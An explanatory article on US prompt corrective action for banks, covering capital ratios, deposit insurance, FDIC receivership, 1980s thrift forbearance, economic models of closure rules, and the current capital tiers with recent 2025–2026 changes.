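# Prompt corrective action: mandatory steps against failing banks, their record, and what they teach about escalating duties for AI

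## What do bank capital, deposit insurance and receivership mean?

Prompt corrective action (PCA) is part of United States banking law that requires regulators to act against a bank as its capital falls. Congress added it in 1991 as section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The section sorts insured banks into five tiers by capital and prescribes harsher steps at each lower tier, ending in closure. The aim is to stop a bank's losses before they reach the fund that protects depositors.

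### Capital, insolvency and illiquidity

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the owners' stake, which equals what the bank owns minus what it owes. For example, a bank might have assets of 100, made up of 20 in cash and government bonds, 30 in home mortgages and 50 in loans to businesses. If it owes its depositors 94, its capital is 6. Any loss on the assets reduces capital by the same amount.

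| | Assets | Deposits | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| After loan losses of 4 | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| After loan losses of 7 | 93 | 94 | −1 |

The bank owes depositors 94 however badly the loans turn out, so the owners absorb the first 6 of losses. In the bottom row, the owners' stake is gone and the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. If it closed that day, somebody other than the owners would lose 1.

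A solvent bank can still run out of cash, a problem called illiquidity. Suppose depositors at the original bank ask for 25 within a week. The bank pays out its cash, sells its government bonds, and still needs 5. Loans are hard to sell quickly, and if buyers offer only 80 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell loans of 6.25 to raise the 5, which reduces its capital by 1.25. If withdrawals reach 44, the bank will have sold loans of 30 for 24, and its capital will be zero. Illiquidity has then made the bank insolvent, although no borrower has missed a payment. It matters just as much for PCA that an insolvent bank can stay open for years if new deposits and loan repayments cover ordinary withdrawals.

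### The leverage ratio and the risk-based ratio

Regulators look at ratios because capital of 6 is ample for a bank with assets of 40 but thin for one with assets of 300. The leverage ratio is Tier 1 capital divided by average total assets. Tier 1 capital, or core capital, consists mainly of tangible equity, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. If all of the example bank's capital is Tier 1, its leverage ratio is 6 ÷ 100, or 6%. After loan losses of 4, the ratio is 2 ÷ 96, or about 2.1%.

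A risk-based capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets instead of total assets. Regulators weight each kind of asset by how risky they consider it. Under the standard American weights, cash and Treasury bonds count at 0%, ordinary home mortgages at 50% and business loans at 100%. The example bank's risk-weighted assets are (20 × 0) + (30 × 0.5) + (50 × 1) = 65, so its ratio is 6 ÷ 65, or 9.2%. If the bank moves 10 from Treasury bonds into business loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to 75 and the ratio drops to 8%, while its leverage ratio stays at 6%.

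PCA uses the leverage ratio and three risk-based ratios. One risk-based ratio uses Tier 1 capital as its numerator. Another adds Tier 2 capital, which, as GAO explains, includes limited amounts of subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other claims) and loan loss reserves. The third, part of the rules since 2015, counts only common equity Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common stock and retained profits. Using several measures makes sense because each misses some risks. The leverage ratio treats a Treasury bond and a speculative construction loan the same. The risk-based ratios depend on official risk weights, so a bank can hold a lot of an asset whose weight is too low and still report a healthy ratio.

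### Book value and market value

All of these ratios start from book values, the figures in the bank's own accounts. The accounts record a loan as the amount owed minus an allowance for expected losses, which the bank's managers estimate. They record bonds that the bank intends to hold until maturity at roughly what it paid for them. Book value can differ greatly from market value, the price a buyer would pay today, even if no borrower defaults.

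Rising interest rates are the usual reason. Between June 30 and September 30, 2026, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44% to 5.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). A ten-year bond issued at the June yield pays 4.44 a year on a face value of 100. Once new bonds pay 5.29, the older bond is worth about 93.5. A bank with 6 in capital and 100 in assets, half of them in such bonds, would have lost about 3.2 at market prices. That is more than half its capital, yet its leverage ratio might not have changed.

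Across the industry, unrealized losses on securities rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion in those three months, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits, described the banks' capital as strong. Walker (2026) reported in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3* that the unrealized losses recorded in large regional banks' accounts grew by $18 billion in the quarter and reached 15% of core capital. The case for using book value depends on a bank being able to wait. A bank that holds a Treasury bond to maturity gets its money back in full, and valuing everything at market prices would make capital swing with interest rates. But if depositors leave, the bank has to sell its securities at market value.

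### Deposit insurance and who bears the loss

When an insured bank fails, the FDIC covers its depositors' losses, usually up to $250,000 each, as GAO notes. Congress created the agency in 1933, after waves of bank runs. Runs feed on themselves because the first depositors to withdraw get all their money and the last may get none. With insurance, depositors who have doubts about a bank no longer have this reason to rush to withdraw.

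Deposit insurance also removes much of depositors' reason to check a bank's health. Someone with $50,000 in a bank gets the same $50,000 back whether the bank's capital is 10% of its assets or nothing, so a weak bank can keep raising deposits at close to the rates a sound one pays. Economists call this moral hazard, and it makes risk more attractive to the bank's owners. Suppose losses have cut a bank's capital to 1, and its managers can place a bet that gains 10 or loses 12 with equal odds. On average the bet loses 1, but the owners gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only their remaining 1 if it fails, while the other 11 falls on someone else. Uninsured depositors would have reason to object to such a bet, but insured ones have almost none, so much of the monitoring is left to regulators.

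Deposits above the insurance limit are substantial. Estimated uninsured domestic deposits rose by $317.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the rise in total domestic deposits (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Uninsured depositors have a reason to watch their bank, but they are also the most likely to join a run on it.

When a bank fails, its shareholders lose first, then bondholders and other general creditors, and depositors last. The FDIC pays insured depositors and takes over their claims on the failed bank. Suppose the example bank has 80 in insured deposits and 14 in uninsured ones, and its assets bring in only 88. Ignoring expenses, each dollar of deposits recovers about 94 cents. The FDIC pays out 80, gets back 74.9 and loses 5.1, and the uninsured depositors lose 0.9 in total.

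The FDIC's share comes out of the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay for. In the last quarter of 2025 the fund took in $3.0 billion in levies on banks and $1.2 billion in interest on Treasury securities, according to E. Marshall Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*. By the middle of 2026 it held $161.1 billion, or 1.48% of the deposits it insures, the FDIC (2026) announced. The legal minimum for this percentage, called the reserve ratio, is 1.35%. The fund regained that level only in 2025, after almost five years under a plan to rebuild it, according to RegReport's *Profitability down for banks at midyear, continuing decline from year ago* (2025).

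Most failures cost the fund only a small fraction of that sum. When Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank in Philadelphia failed in August 2026, the expected cost to the fund was $5.5 million (Sanneh, 2026, *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*). Many failures at once can exhaust the fund, which stood at minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, according to GAO. Insured depositors still lost nothing, because the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury and charge the surviving banks more, and those banks ultimately paid for the failures.

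### The regulators and how they watch a bank

A bank's main federal regulator depends on who chartered it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees federally chartered banks. State-chartered banks answer to the Federal Reserve if they have joined the Federal Reserve System and to the FDIC if they have not. The Federal Reserve also oversees the holding companies that own banks. Until 2011 a fourth agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised savings associations, or thrifts, which specialize in home loans. Congress then abolished it and divided its work among the other three. The FDIC has a second role at every insured bank because its fund pays if the bank fails.

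Examiners usually visit each bank every 12 to 18 months to look at loan files and test how the bank manages its risks. Between visits, regulators rely on the Call Report, a set of accounts that each bank prepares itself and files every quarter. Staff run the figures through screening tools and put banks that show signs of strain on watch lists.

An examination ends in a CAMELS rating, named for its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, traces the system to 1979. Examiners score each part from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. GAO describes composites of 1 and 2 as satisfactory and 3 to 5 as showing varying degrees of trouble. A composite of 4 or 5 puts a bank on the FDIC's problem bank list, which included 39 of the 4,205 insured institutions in the third quarter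 of 2026. The public learns how many banks are on the list but not which ones. The ratings are "highly confidential", according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), because news of a bad score could start a run.

How much CAMELS ratings should depend on judgment remains unsettled. In May 2026 the agencies' joint body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), proposed to tie the ratings more closely to banks' financial soundness, in what Morgan Lewis calls the first major revision since 1996. The proposal would end the "special consideration" that the management score now gets in the composite rating, and would stress material financial risks over faults in policies, procedures and paperwork, according to the law firm Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). Congress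 tied PCA mainly to capital ratios, which outsiders can check against a bank's public Call Report, whereas they cannot check a CAMELS rating.

Regulators have some choice in how they respond to a bank's problems, and GAO divides their options into informal and formal actions. Informal actions include a commitment letter from the bank, a board resolution adopted at the regulator's request, and a memorandum of understanding. Regulators do not publish these and cannot enforce them with sanctions. They tend to use them for milder problems or when they trust the managers to fix things. Formal actions are public and enforceable. They include cease-and-desist orders, fines, orders that remove people from the bank or bar them from the industry, PCA directives, and the end of the bank's deposit insurance. Regulators usually move from milder to stricter actions as a bank gets worse, but GAO warns that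 a bank can deteriorate so fast that it skips stages.

### What happens in a receivership

An insured bank that fails goes into receivership instead of through the ordinary bankruptcy courts. The FDIC takes it over and sells or winds up its business. While the bank is still open, FDIC staff draw up a strategic resolution plan, which the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2022) describes as the operational guide for closing the institution. They also value the bank's assets and, as the lawyers Kennelly and Owens explain, typically ask healthy banks for bids before it closes.

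The FDIC then compares the bids with its own estimate of what liquidation would cost, and must ordinarily choose the option that costs the fund least. For the example bank, paying off the insured depositors and selling the assets piecemeal would cost 5.1 plus expenses. Suppose a rival bank offers to take over all 94 in deposits and the 88 in assets if the FDIC adds 5 in cash. The rival would get 93 to cover debts of 94, and may gladly accept the shortfall of 1 to gain the failed bank's customers. The FDIC accepts the offer because 5 is less than 5.1, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing because the cheapest bid happened to include their deposits.

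The authority that chartered the bank usually closes it on a Friday and appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the shareholders and managers lose control. In a sale of the kind just described, which the FDIC calls a purchase and assumption, the acquiring bank takes over the deposits and some or all of the assets over the weekend. Branches often reopen on Monday under a new name. If no bid beats liquidation, the FDIC pays insured depositors directly. An older FDIC handbook lists a third method, open bank assistance, in which the agency put money into a failing bank to keep it going.

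The FDIC's *The Resolutions Process* notes that speed matters because closing a small bank disrupts its town and closing a very large one may disrupt the national economy. Very large banks are also harder to sell in two days. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the FDIC now plans for either selling such a bank over a weekend or running it briefly while looking for buyers.

Uninsured depositors whose money did not pass to a buyer become creditors of the receivership. They may get part of it quickly as an advance dividend, which the FDIC's *Glossary* defines as a payment based on a conservative estimate of the receivership's final value. The receiver then sells the remaining assets, which can take years, and divides the proceeds between the FDIC and the other creditors.

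## Why did Congress order regulators to act instead of leaving it to their judgement?

American regulators had the power to restrain and close weak banks long before 1991, but during the 1980s they often chose not to use it, hoping that weak institutions would recover. Economists call this forbearance, and it was most costly among the thrifts (savings and loan associations).

### How regulators kept insolvent thrifts open

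At the end of the 1970s, most thrifts funded fixed-rate mortgages that ran for decades with deposits that savers could soon withdraw. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Thrifts had to pay savers more than the old mortgages earned, and they could sell the mortgages only at a large loss. The number of insolvent thrifts, most of which stayed open, rose from 43 of 3,993 in 1980 to 415 in 1982 and 705 in 1985, more than a fifth of the industry.

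The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated thrifts, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured their deposits. As losses grew, the Bank Board cut the capital it required from 5% in 1980 to 3% in 1982. Its rules were even looser for newer thrifts, and a new thrift with $2 million of capital could grow to $1.3 billion in assets in about a year.

The Bank Board also changed its accounting rules to let thrifts postpone reporting losses and count more kinds of instrument as capital. For example, if a thrift took over an insolvent rival with $90 million in assets and $100 million in debts, it could record the missing $10 million as an asset called goodwill. It could then write off the goodwill over decades, although nobody could sell it to pay depositors. This spared FSLIC from having to pay someone to take over the rival. But thrifts with little real capital now met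 the capital requirement on paper, which gave the Bank Board weaker grounds for intervening.

Regulators were lenient partly because FSLIC was short of money. In 1983 it had about $6 billion to meet claims of about $25 billion. Closing an insolvent thrift meant paying its depositors at once, whereas leaving it open cost the insurer nothing that year. The Reagan administration did not want to spend taxpayers' money or alarm the public with closures. When Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, tried to tighten the rules and add examiners after a large fraud in 1984, neither the industry nor the administration supported him. In 1987 five senators who had received contributions from the thrift owner Charles Keating met regulators to discuss the examination of his thrift.

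The rationale for forbearance was that thrifts might earn their way back to health if interest rates fell. Rates fell, but by 1983 a tenth of thrifts, holding 35% of the industry's assets, were insolvent even under ordinary accounting rules. Congress had meanwhile let thrifts lend on commercial property, hoping they would diversify. Home mortgages fell from over 80% of thrift assets in 1980 to less than 60% in 1986. Examinations fell too, from 5.4 per billion dollars of assets in 1980 to 2.4 in 1984. When property prices fell in the Southwest in 1986, a second, larger wave of failures began.

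Congress abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC in 1989 and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the remaining insolvent thrifts. FSLIC and the new corporation closed 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets from 1986 to 1995. By the end of 1999, the closures had cost taxpayers $123.8 billion and the thrift industry another $29.1 billion. Commercial banks were failing too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve put the cost of resolving 1,617 banks and 1,295 thrifts between 1980 and 1994 at $197.6 billion.

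It is hard to say how much of this bill was due to forbearance. *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?* (2022) finds that thrifts were in worse financial condition than commercial banks when they failed, which it attributes to diluted closure standards. About 9% of thrifts failed, compared with 2% of banks. But thrifts also held far more long-term mortgages when interest rates rose, so many would have failed even under strict regulators, who would have had a better chance of closing them before they lost still more on property.

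### Why an insolvent bank gambles

The moral hazard of deposit insurance is strongest around the point of insolvency. Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and insured deposits of 100, and its managers can place a bet that gains 10 or loses 20 with equal odds.

| | Assets | Owners' share | Insurer's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator closes the bank today | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Bet succeeds | 108 | 8 | 0 |
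| Bet fails | 78 | 0 | 22 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 93 | 4 | 11 |

The bet reduces the bank's assets by 5 on average. But the owners, who would get nothing if the bank closed today, expect to gain 4, and the insurer's expected loss rises from 2 to 11. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". It need not involve fraud, which by most estimates accounted for only 10% to 15% of the government's losses on thrifts.

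By the same arithmetic, a regulator should not wait for insolvency. If the bank had capital of 20, its owners would bear the whole loss when the bet failed, so they would turn it down. With capital of 10, they would end up with 20 or nothing, which averages the 10 they already have. At any level below 10 the bet favors them, even while the bank is still solvent and, in most cases, would meet its capital requirement.

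A gambling bank can also keep raising money to gamble with. *Bank Failures* (2026) summarizes work by Martin, Puri and Ufier showing that insured deposits tend to flow into failing banks and offset withdrawals by uninsured depositors. An insolvent thrift could therefore grow quickly by offering slightly higher interest, and placing larger bets was one of the few ways it could hope to become solvent again.

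### What GAO found at 72 banks

Thrift regulators had an insurer with no money and oversaw an industry with powerful allies. Commercial bank regulators were in a better position, and Congress asked GAO to find out whether they acted sooner. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) began with the 2,720 banks that had a composite rating of 3, 4 or 5 in January 1988. Regulatory offices in San Francisco, Chicago and Dallas had examined 1,494 of them. GAO drew 72 of those at random, divided equally among the three cities and the three regulators, and followed each bank through examination reports, enforcement files and interviews until September 1990.

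The reviewers concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases. At 26 of these banks, the unsafe practices that had drained capital remained uncorrected. At 35, managers had failed to comply fully with earlier enforcement actions, had repeatedly broken banking rules, or were suspected of insider dealing.

Regulators usually knew about the trouble. At least a year before the sampling date, examiners had recorded serious problems with earnings at 71% of the banks, assets at 61% and management at 47%. Typically, poor lending policies led to bad loans, then to weak earnings, and finally to a fall in capital. Yet regulators mostly waited for capital to fall below the minimum before they acted forcefully. They told GAO that they preferred to work with cooperative managers, and they worried that a formal order would scare off investors who might put new capital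 into the bank.

Banks tended to do better when regulators took stronger action. Twenty-two banks both rebuilt their capital and dealt with the cause of its decline, and regulators had taken the strongest action available at 15 of them. Another 20 banks did neither, and at 14 of them regulators could have taken stronger formal action but did not. The association was statistically significant, so GAO extended the result to all 1,494 banks in the three areas, though not to the whole country.

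This evidence is weaker than an experiment's. Regulators chose which banks to treat forcefully, and they may have chosen the ones they expected to respond. The reviewers also knew how each bank had turned out when they judged whether its regulator had done enough. The finding that examiners saw the problems early is less open to these objections, because it is based on reports written before capital ran short.

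GAO proposed a "tripwire" system, in which set measures of a bank's condition would require regulators to take increasingly strong action. The earliest tripwires would catch weak management controls before they led to many bad loans. Later ones would respond to problems in assets, earnings or liquidity that had not yet affected capital, then to capital below the minimum, and finally to capital that was nearly gone. A regulator could waive an action but would have to justify doing so in writing and get approval.

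All three regulators agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they objected to tripwires for every part of a bank's business. They doubted that management quality could be quantified and wanted freedom to weigh the facts of each case. GAO replied that such measures were possible and that tripwires would reduce discretion without removing it.

### The case for binding regulators in advance

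The argument for binding rules is that even capable regulators with good information tend to wait to act against failing banks. If regulators had merely made mistakes in the 1980s, better training and more examiners might have been enough.

Deposit insurance makes runs less likely, so the decision to close an insolvent bank falls mostly to officials. According to *Bank Failures*, closure by supervisors may be less disruptive and less costly than a run, but it also gives supervisors more room for forbearance.

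Officials may also have personal reasons to delay. A closure is public, and people may blame the regulator in charge. The cost of delay is hidden at first and often falls on a successor. In the gambling example, closing the bank means a certain failure today, while waiting means one chance in two of a failure later. An official who wants few failures during a term of office would prefer to wait, even though waiting raises the insurer's expected loss from 2 to 11. Commercial bank regulators have tended to put off costs, and political influence has affected which banks they closed.

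The Treasury was more cautious about this premise. Its 1991 report to Congress on banking reform noted the common allegation that regulators had the tools to control risk but lacked the incentive to use them. According to the inspectors general, the report concluded that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether regulators had delayed improperly. A regulator who waits out of self-interest leaves much the same records as one who honestly believes the bank will recover.

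Even a regulator who cares only about the insurance fund has trouble keeping a promise to be strict. Suppose closing a bank would cost the fund 5, because its loans would sell for less than they are worth to the bank, while leaving it open would cost 3 on average. When the regulator has to decide, leaving the bank open is better for the fund. But the bank's managers can foresee this. If they had been sure the regulator would close the bank, they might have avoided the risky loans, and the fund would have lost nothing. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, because the best policy to announce differs from the best one to carry out later.

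*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models this problem as a game between a bank and a regulator. In the model, the regulator has discretion over closure and cannot commit to a decision beforehand, so a threat to close the bank influences it only if the regulator would want to carry out the threat when the time came. Such a regulator may leave a bank open even though it would have liked to commit itself to closing it.

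A law that requires closure gives the threat of closure some credibility, because the regulator can no longer easily choose to keep the bank open. Repeated dealings might also help, because a regulator who expects to face the same choice many times has a reason to protect its reputation for keeping its word, according to *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* (Kasa and Spiegel, 2008). Experience in the 1980s suggests that this reason is weak when the official in charge will soon leave and the insurer is short of money.

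The argument so far supports binding regulators to some policy. Requiring them to close every bank whose capital falls to a fixed level is justified only if that rule also leads to fewer costly errors than a more flexible policy would. Several formal models suggest that it may not.

### When delay can be the better policy

Kasa and Spiegel model a regulator who has difficulty telling bad luck from bad management. A bank's net worth at the end of the period is the sum of its managers' effort, a shock that hits all banks and a shock that hits only that bank, but the regulator sees only the total. Because the owners have limited liability, they put in less effort than would be best for society. Kasa and Spiegel compare a rule that closes any bank whose net worth falls below a fixed level with one that closes any bank whose net worth falls far enough below the industry average.

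Suppose the second rule closes a bank when its capital ratio is 6 percentage points below average. In a normal year, with an average of 8%, it closes banks at 2%. If a recession cuts the average to 5%, it closes them only at −1%, so it is more lenient in bad years than in good ones. It gets the same effort from bankers at a lower cost to taxpayers than the fixed rule, because it punishes fewer banks for a shock that hit all of them.

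But this rule also needs a regulator who keeps promises. After the shock, the regulator in the model would like to close the unlucky banks as well, to stop them from gambling. The model also assumes that banks are alike and cannot choose to make their results more variable, but a bank at −1% that could do so would have strong reason to try.

Kasa and Spiegel then looked at closures among more than 12,000 American commercial banks from 1992 to 1997. Both a bank's own condition and the average condition of banks in its home state helped predict whether it closed. This suggests that regulators continued to judge banks against others in the same state after the 1991 law took effect.

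Kocherlakota and Shim (2007), in *Forbearance and Prompt Corrective Action*, found a different condition for delay. In their model, entrepreneurs with profitable long-term projects borrow from depositors through banks, and taxpayers insure the depositors. Entrepreneurs put up collateral, such as land, and repay only because they would otherwise lose it. The collateral's value can collapse for reasons unrelated to the projects. Entrepreneurs can then stop repaying, and taxpayers must cover the depositors' losses. The projects are still as good as before, so liquidating them early wastes their future returns.

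The regulator cannot always wait, because taxpayers must agree to the arrangement at the outset. They will insure depositors only if the premiums they collect in good times cover the expected cost of bailouts. If a collapse is unlikely, taxpayers will usually collect premiums, and they can afford to let the projects run even when a bailout has become certain. If it is likely, they collect too rarely to cover that cost, so the regulator must recover some money by liquidating projects, in some cases as soon as the collateral loses its value.

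Suppose, for example, that there are two periods, projects grow by 20% in each, liquidation itself wastes nothing, and collateral that collapses never recovers. Kocherlakota and Shim's formulas then imply that the regulator should never liquidate if the chance of a collapse is below about 17% per period. Between about 17% and 25%, it should liquidate only if the collapse comes in the final period. Above 25%, it should liquidate at least part of the projects whenever collateral collapses. Two banking systems with the same losses may therefore need opposite responses, depending on how likely those losses seemed beforehand.

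Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's regulators may have been right to keep weak banks open after land prices fell in the 1990s. This conclusion depends heavily on the absence of moral hazard from their model. Banks in the model do not respond to leniency by taking more risk, so it excludes the gambling that made forbearance toward thrifts so expensive. Shim's 2004 paper did include moral hazard, with a banker who secretly chooses how much effort to make and secretly observes the returns. In that model, the regulator should act promptly but partly at random, closing some undercapitalized banks and rescuing others. As Kocherlakota and Shim point out, the best response depends on the kind of shock that caused the losses, which a bank's current balance sheet does not show.

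Strict rules may also change how depositors behave. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, modeled a regulator that announces how long it will wait before taking over a bank that is losing deposits. In the model, the regulator then either sells the remaining assets or manages them less skillfully than the bank did. Depositors who expect an early takeover may run sooner to get their money out first. This matters mainly for uninsured deposits. Closing many banks at once creates further problems, because few healthy banks are left to buy them and the sales may weaken confidence in the rest.

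These models weaken the case for one fixed closing point in all conditions, but they do much less to justify the discretion regulators had in the 1980s. A regulator who followed them would have to know whether a bank was unlucky or reckless, or how likely a collapse had seemed years earlier, and then resist pressure to call every failing bank unlucky. Thrift regulators blamed high interest rates, with some justification, but kept waiting after rates had eased.

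### From the proposals to the 1991 Act

The academic plan behind the law was structured early intervention and resolution, which the finance economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed in the late 1980s. Regulators would sort banks by capital and publish in advance what would happen at each level. As a bank's capital fell, regulators would first be allowed and then required to restrict it, for instance by stopping dividends and limiting growth. If the bank kept declining, they would have to close it while its capital was still a few percent of its assets. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a private group of banking experts to which both economists belonged, adopted and promoted the plan.

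Closing a bank early was meant to protect the insurer completely. If a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 97 when it closes, and its assets sell for what the regulator thinks they are worth, the insurer loses nothing and the owners get back 3. Owners who expected to lose control at that point would have a reason to raise new capital or sell the bank first. For this to work, regulators had to measure capital at market value. Benston and Kaufman accepted that runs and bad loans would still ruin some banks, but wanted the owners and uninsured creditors to bear the losses.

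By early 1991 the idea had official support. In February the Treasury recommended sorting banks into capital "zones" with progressively harsher sanctions, and used the phrase "prompt corrective action". In March GAO's *Deposit Insurance Reform* included tripwires in a wider program that would also strengthen banks' internal controls and financial reporting. The Treasury tied the required steps to capital, while GAO wanted regulators to act on unsafe practices before capital began to fall.

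The Bank of New England failed in January 1991 after years of rapid property lending, and it became an example in the debate. GAO told Congress that September that tripwires would have forced the OCC to take enforcement action as early as 1985, and more forceful action by 1987 at the latest. GAO was judging in hindsight, and tripwires are harder to set correctly before a failure. The House and Senate banking committees had by then already approved bills that largely followed the tripwire approach.

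Late in 1991, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which included parts of each plan. Section 38 set up the capital tiers, and its stated purpose was to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. Section 39 required regulators to write standards for other matters, including management, asset quality and earnings, and to act against banks that fell short.

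The Act was weaker than Benston and Kaufman had wanted. It relied on book values and left regulators to set most of the capital thresholds. The lowest tier begins when a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. Suppose a bank reports exactly 2%, but its loans would sell for less than their book value, and the gap equals 5% of its total assets. Its real capital is −3%, so the insurer has lost money before the duty to close the bank begins. Congress also attached exceptions to that duty.

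GAO's early tripwires lasted only a few years. Banks complained about the burden of section 39, and in 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings. It also let regulators issue the remaining standards as guidelines instead of binding regulations. Regulators did so in 1995, which let them decide how and when to act against a bank that missed the standards, as the inspectors general explain. From then on, the steps regulators had to take depended almost entirely on capital, which had usually been the last measure to fall at GAO's 72 banks.

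## What must happen at each capital tier?

Congress set a number in section 38 only for the lowest capital tier, which according to the U.S. Code must begin at tangible equity of no less than 2% of total assets. It described the other tiers in words and left the numbers to regulators. A well capitalized bank "significantly exceeds" the minimum for every capital measure, and an adequately capitalized bank meets every minimum. An undercapitalized bank misses at least one, and a significantly undercapitalized bank misses at least one by a wide margin. Regulators can therefore change most thresholds without a new law, and they have done so several times.

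### The five tiers and their thresholds

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each have a PCA rule for the banks they oversee, with the same main thresholds. The thresholds below are those in force in 2026, from the online text of the OCC's rule, eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*.

| Tier | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Supplementary leverage ratio (largest banks) | Tangible equity to total assets |
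| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | – | – |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | 3% or more | – |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% | below 3% | – |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% | – | – |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | – | 2% or less |

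Tangible equity here means Tier 1 capital plus any perpetual preferred stock that Tier 1 capital leaves out. The supplementary leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by a broader total than the ordinary leverage ratio does, including some off-balance-sheet commitments such as unused credit lines. It applies mainly to banks in groups with $250 billion or more in assets.

A bank's worst ratio determines its tier, and it must pass every test in the top row to be well capitalized. For example, a bank with a leverage ratio of 6% clears the 5% line, but if its total risk-based ratio is only 9.2%, it is adequately capitalized. Even a bank with excellent ratios misses the top tier if a regulator has ordered it to keep its capital at a specific level.

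Low risk-based ratios can put a bank in the fourth tier but not the lowest, which depends on tangible equity alone. Congress allowed regulators to add a risk-based threshold for the lowest tier, but the OCC's rule has none. Regulators set the tangible equity threshold at 2%, the lowest level Congress permitted. The law's upper limit is 65% of the minimum leverage ratio, or 2.6% at today's minimum of 4%.

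That 2% threshold has stayed the same since the first PCA rules in 1992, but others have risen. Under the 1992 rules, a bank needed a Tier 1 risk-based ratio of 6% to be well capitalized and 4% to be adequately capitalized, and it became significantly undercapitalized below 3%. In 2013, after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators raised these figures to 8%, 6% and 4%. They also added the common equity test and ended a concession that let banks with the best CAMELS rating count as adequately capitalized with a leverage ratio of only 3%. Most of these changes took effect in 2015. They made the early steps apply sooner for many banks, but the duty to close a bank still begins at the 2% threshold.

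A bank enters a new tier when it has notice of the change, not when it loses money. Notice usually comes on the day the bank's quarterly Call Report is due, but it can also come from a final examination report or a letter from the regulator. If something happens between reports that would put the bank in a lower tier, the bank must tell its regulator in writing within 15 days, and the regulator then decides whether to change the tier.

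### Changes to the top tiers in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have recently loosened the standards for being well capitalized at both the largest and the smallest banks. Under a rule adopted in 2014 and effective in 2018, bank subsidiaries of the biggest American banking groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6% to count as well capitalized. The three agencies dropped this condition from April 1, 2026 (Federal Register, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2025). These banks must now hold a buffer above the 3% minimum instead. The buffer equals half of a surcharge that the Federal Reserve calculates from the parent group's importance to the financial system. It is capped at 1%, so the total requirement is at most 4% (Federal Reserve, 2025).

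For example, a bank with $2 trillion in leverage exposure used to need $120 billion of Tier 1 capital to pass this test for the top tier. It now needs at most $80 billion to satisfy the 3% minimum and the buffer. If it dips into the buffer, it faces increasingly strict limits on dividends and some bonuses, but it remains well capitalized as long as its other ratios are high enough. The buffer has therefore replaced the second tier for this ratio. If the bank's supplementary ratio falls below 3%, it drops to the third tier, undercapitalized.

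The agencies estimate that the change cuts the Tier 1 capital this standard requires of the main affected banks by about 37%. They made the change because a bank whose strictest rule is a leverage requirement can swap Treasury bonds for riskier loans without needing more capital. They want the risk-based ratios to be the usual constraint and the leverage ratio to be a backstop. They left the risk-based requirements unchanged, so the banks' actual capital may fall by much less than 37%. For the parent groups, the standards fall by less than 2%, according to the OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025), and most of the capital released from the banks could not go to outside shareholders.

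The Federal Reserve's board approved the change five to two. Governor Lisa Cook, who voted against it, supported an easier standard for the parent groups but worried about capital leaving their banks, Banking Dive reported. Her objection matters for PCA because capital elsewhere in the group protects the Deposit Insurance Fund only if the parent moves it into the bank in time. The agencies point out that parents must act as a source of strength for their banks, but several commenters doubted that a parent could help during a crisis that hit the whole group.

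A 2018 law lets banks with less than $10 billion in assets use a single test, the community bank leverage ratio. To qualify, a bank must also have limited trading activity and few off-balance-sheet commitments. A bank that passes does not have to calculate risk-based ratios, and regulators treat it as having the ratios of a well capitalized bank. Effective July 1, 2026, regulators lowered the required ratio from above 9% to above 8%, the lowest level the law allows.

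The OCC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) estimates that 95% of community banking organizations now qualify for the simpler test, up from 84%. All the newly eligible ones were already well capitalized under the ordinary tests, which require a leverage ratio of 5%, far below the simpler test's 8%. By mid-2025, fewer than half of the qualifying organizations had chosen the simpler test, and the median leverage ratio among those that did was 11.9%. The lower requirement has therefore changed small banks' reporting more than their capital tiers.

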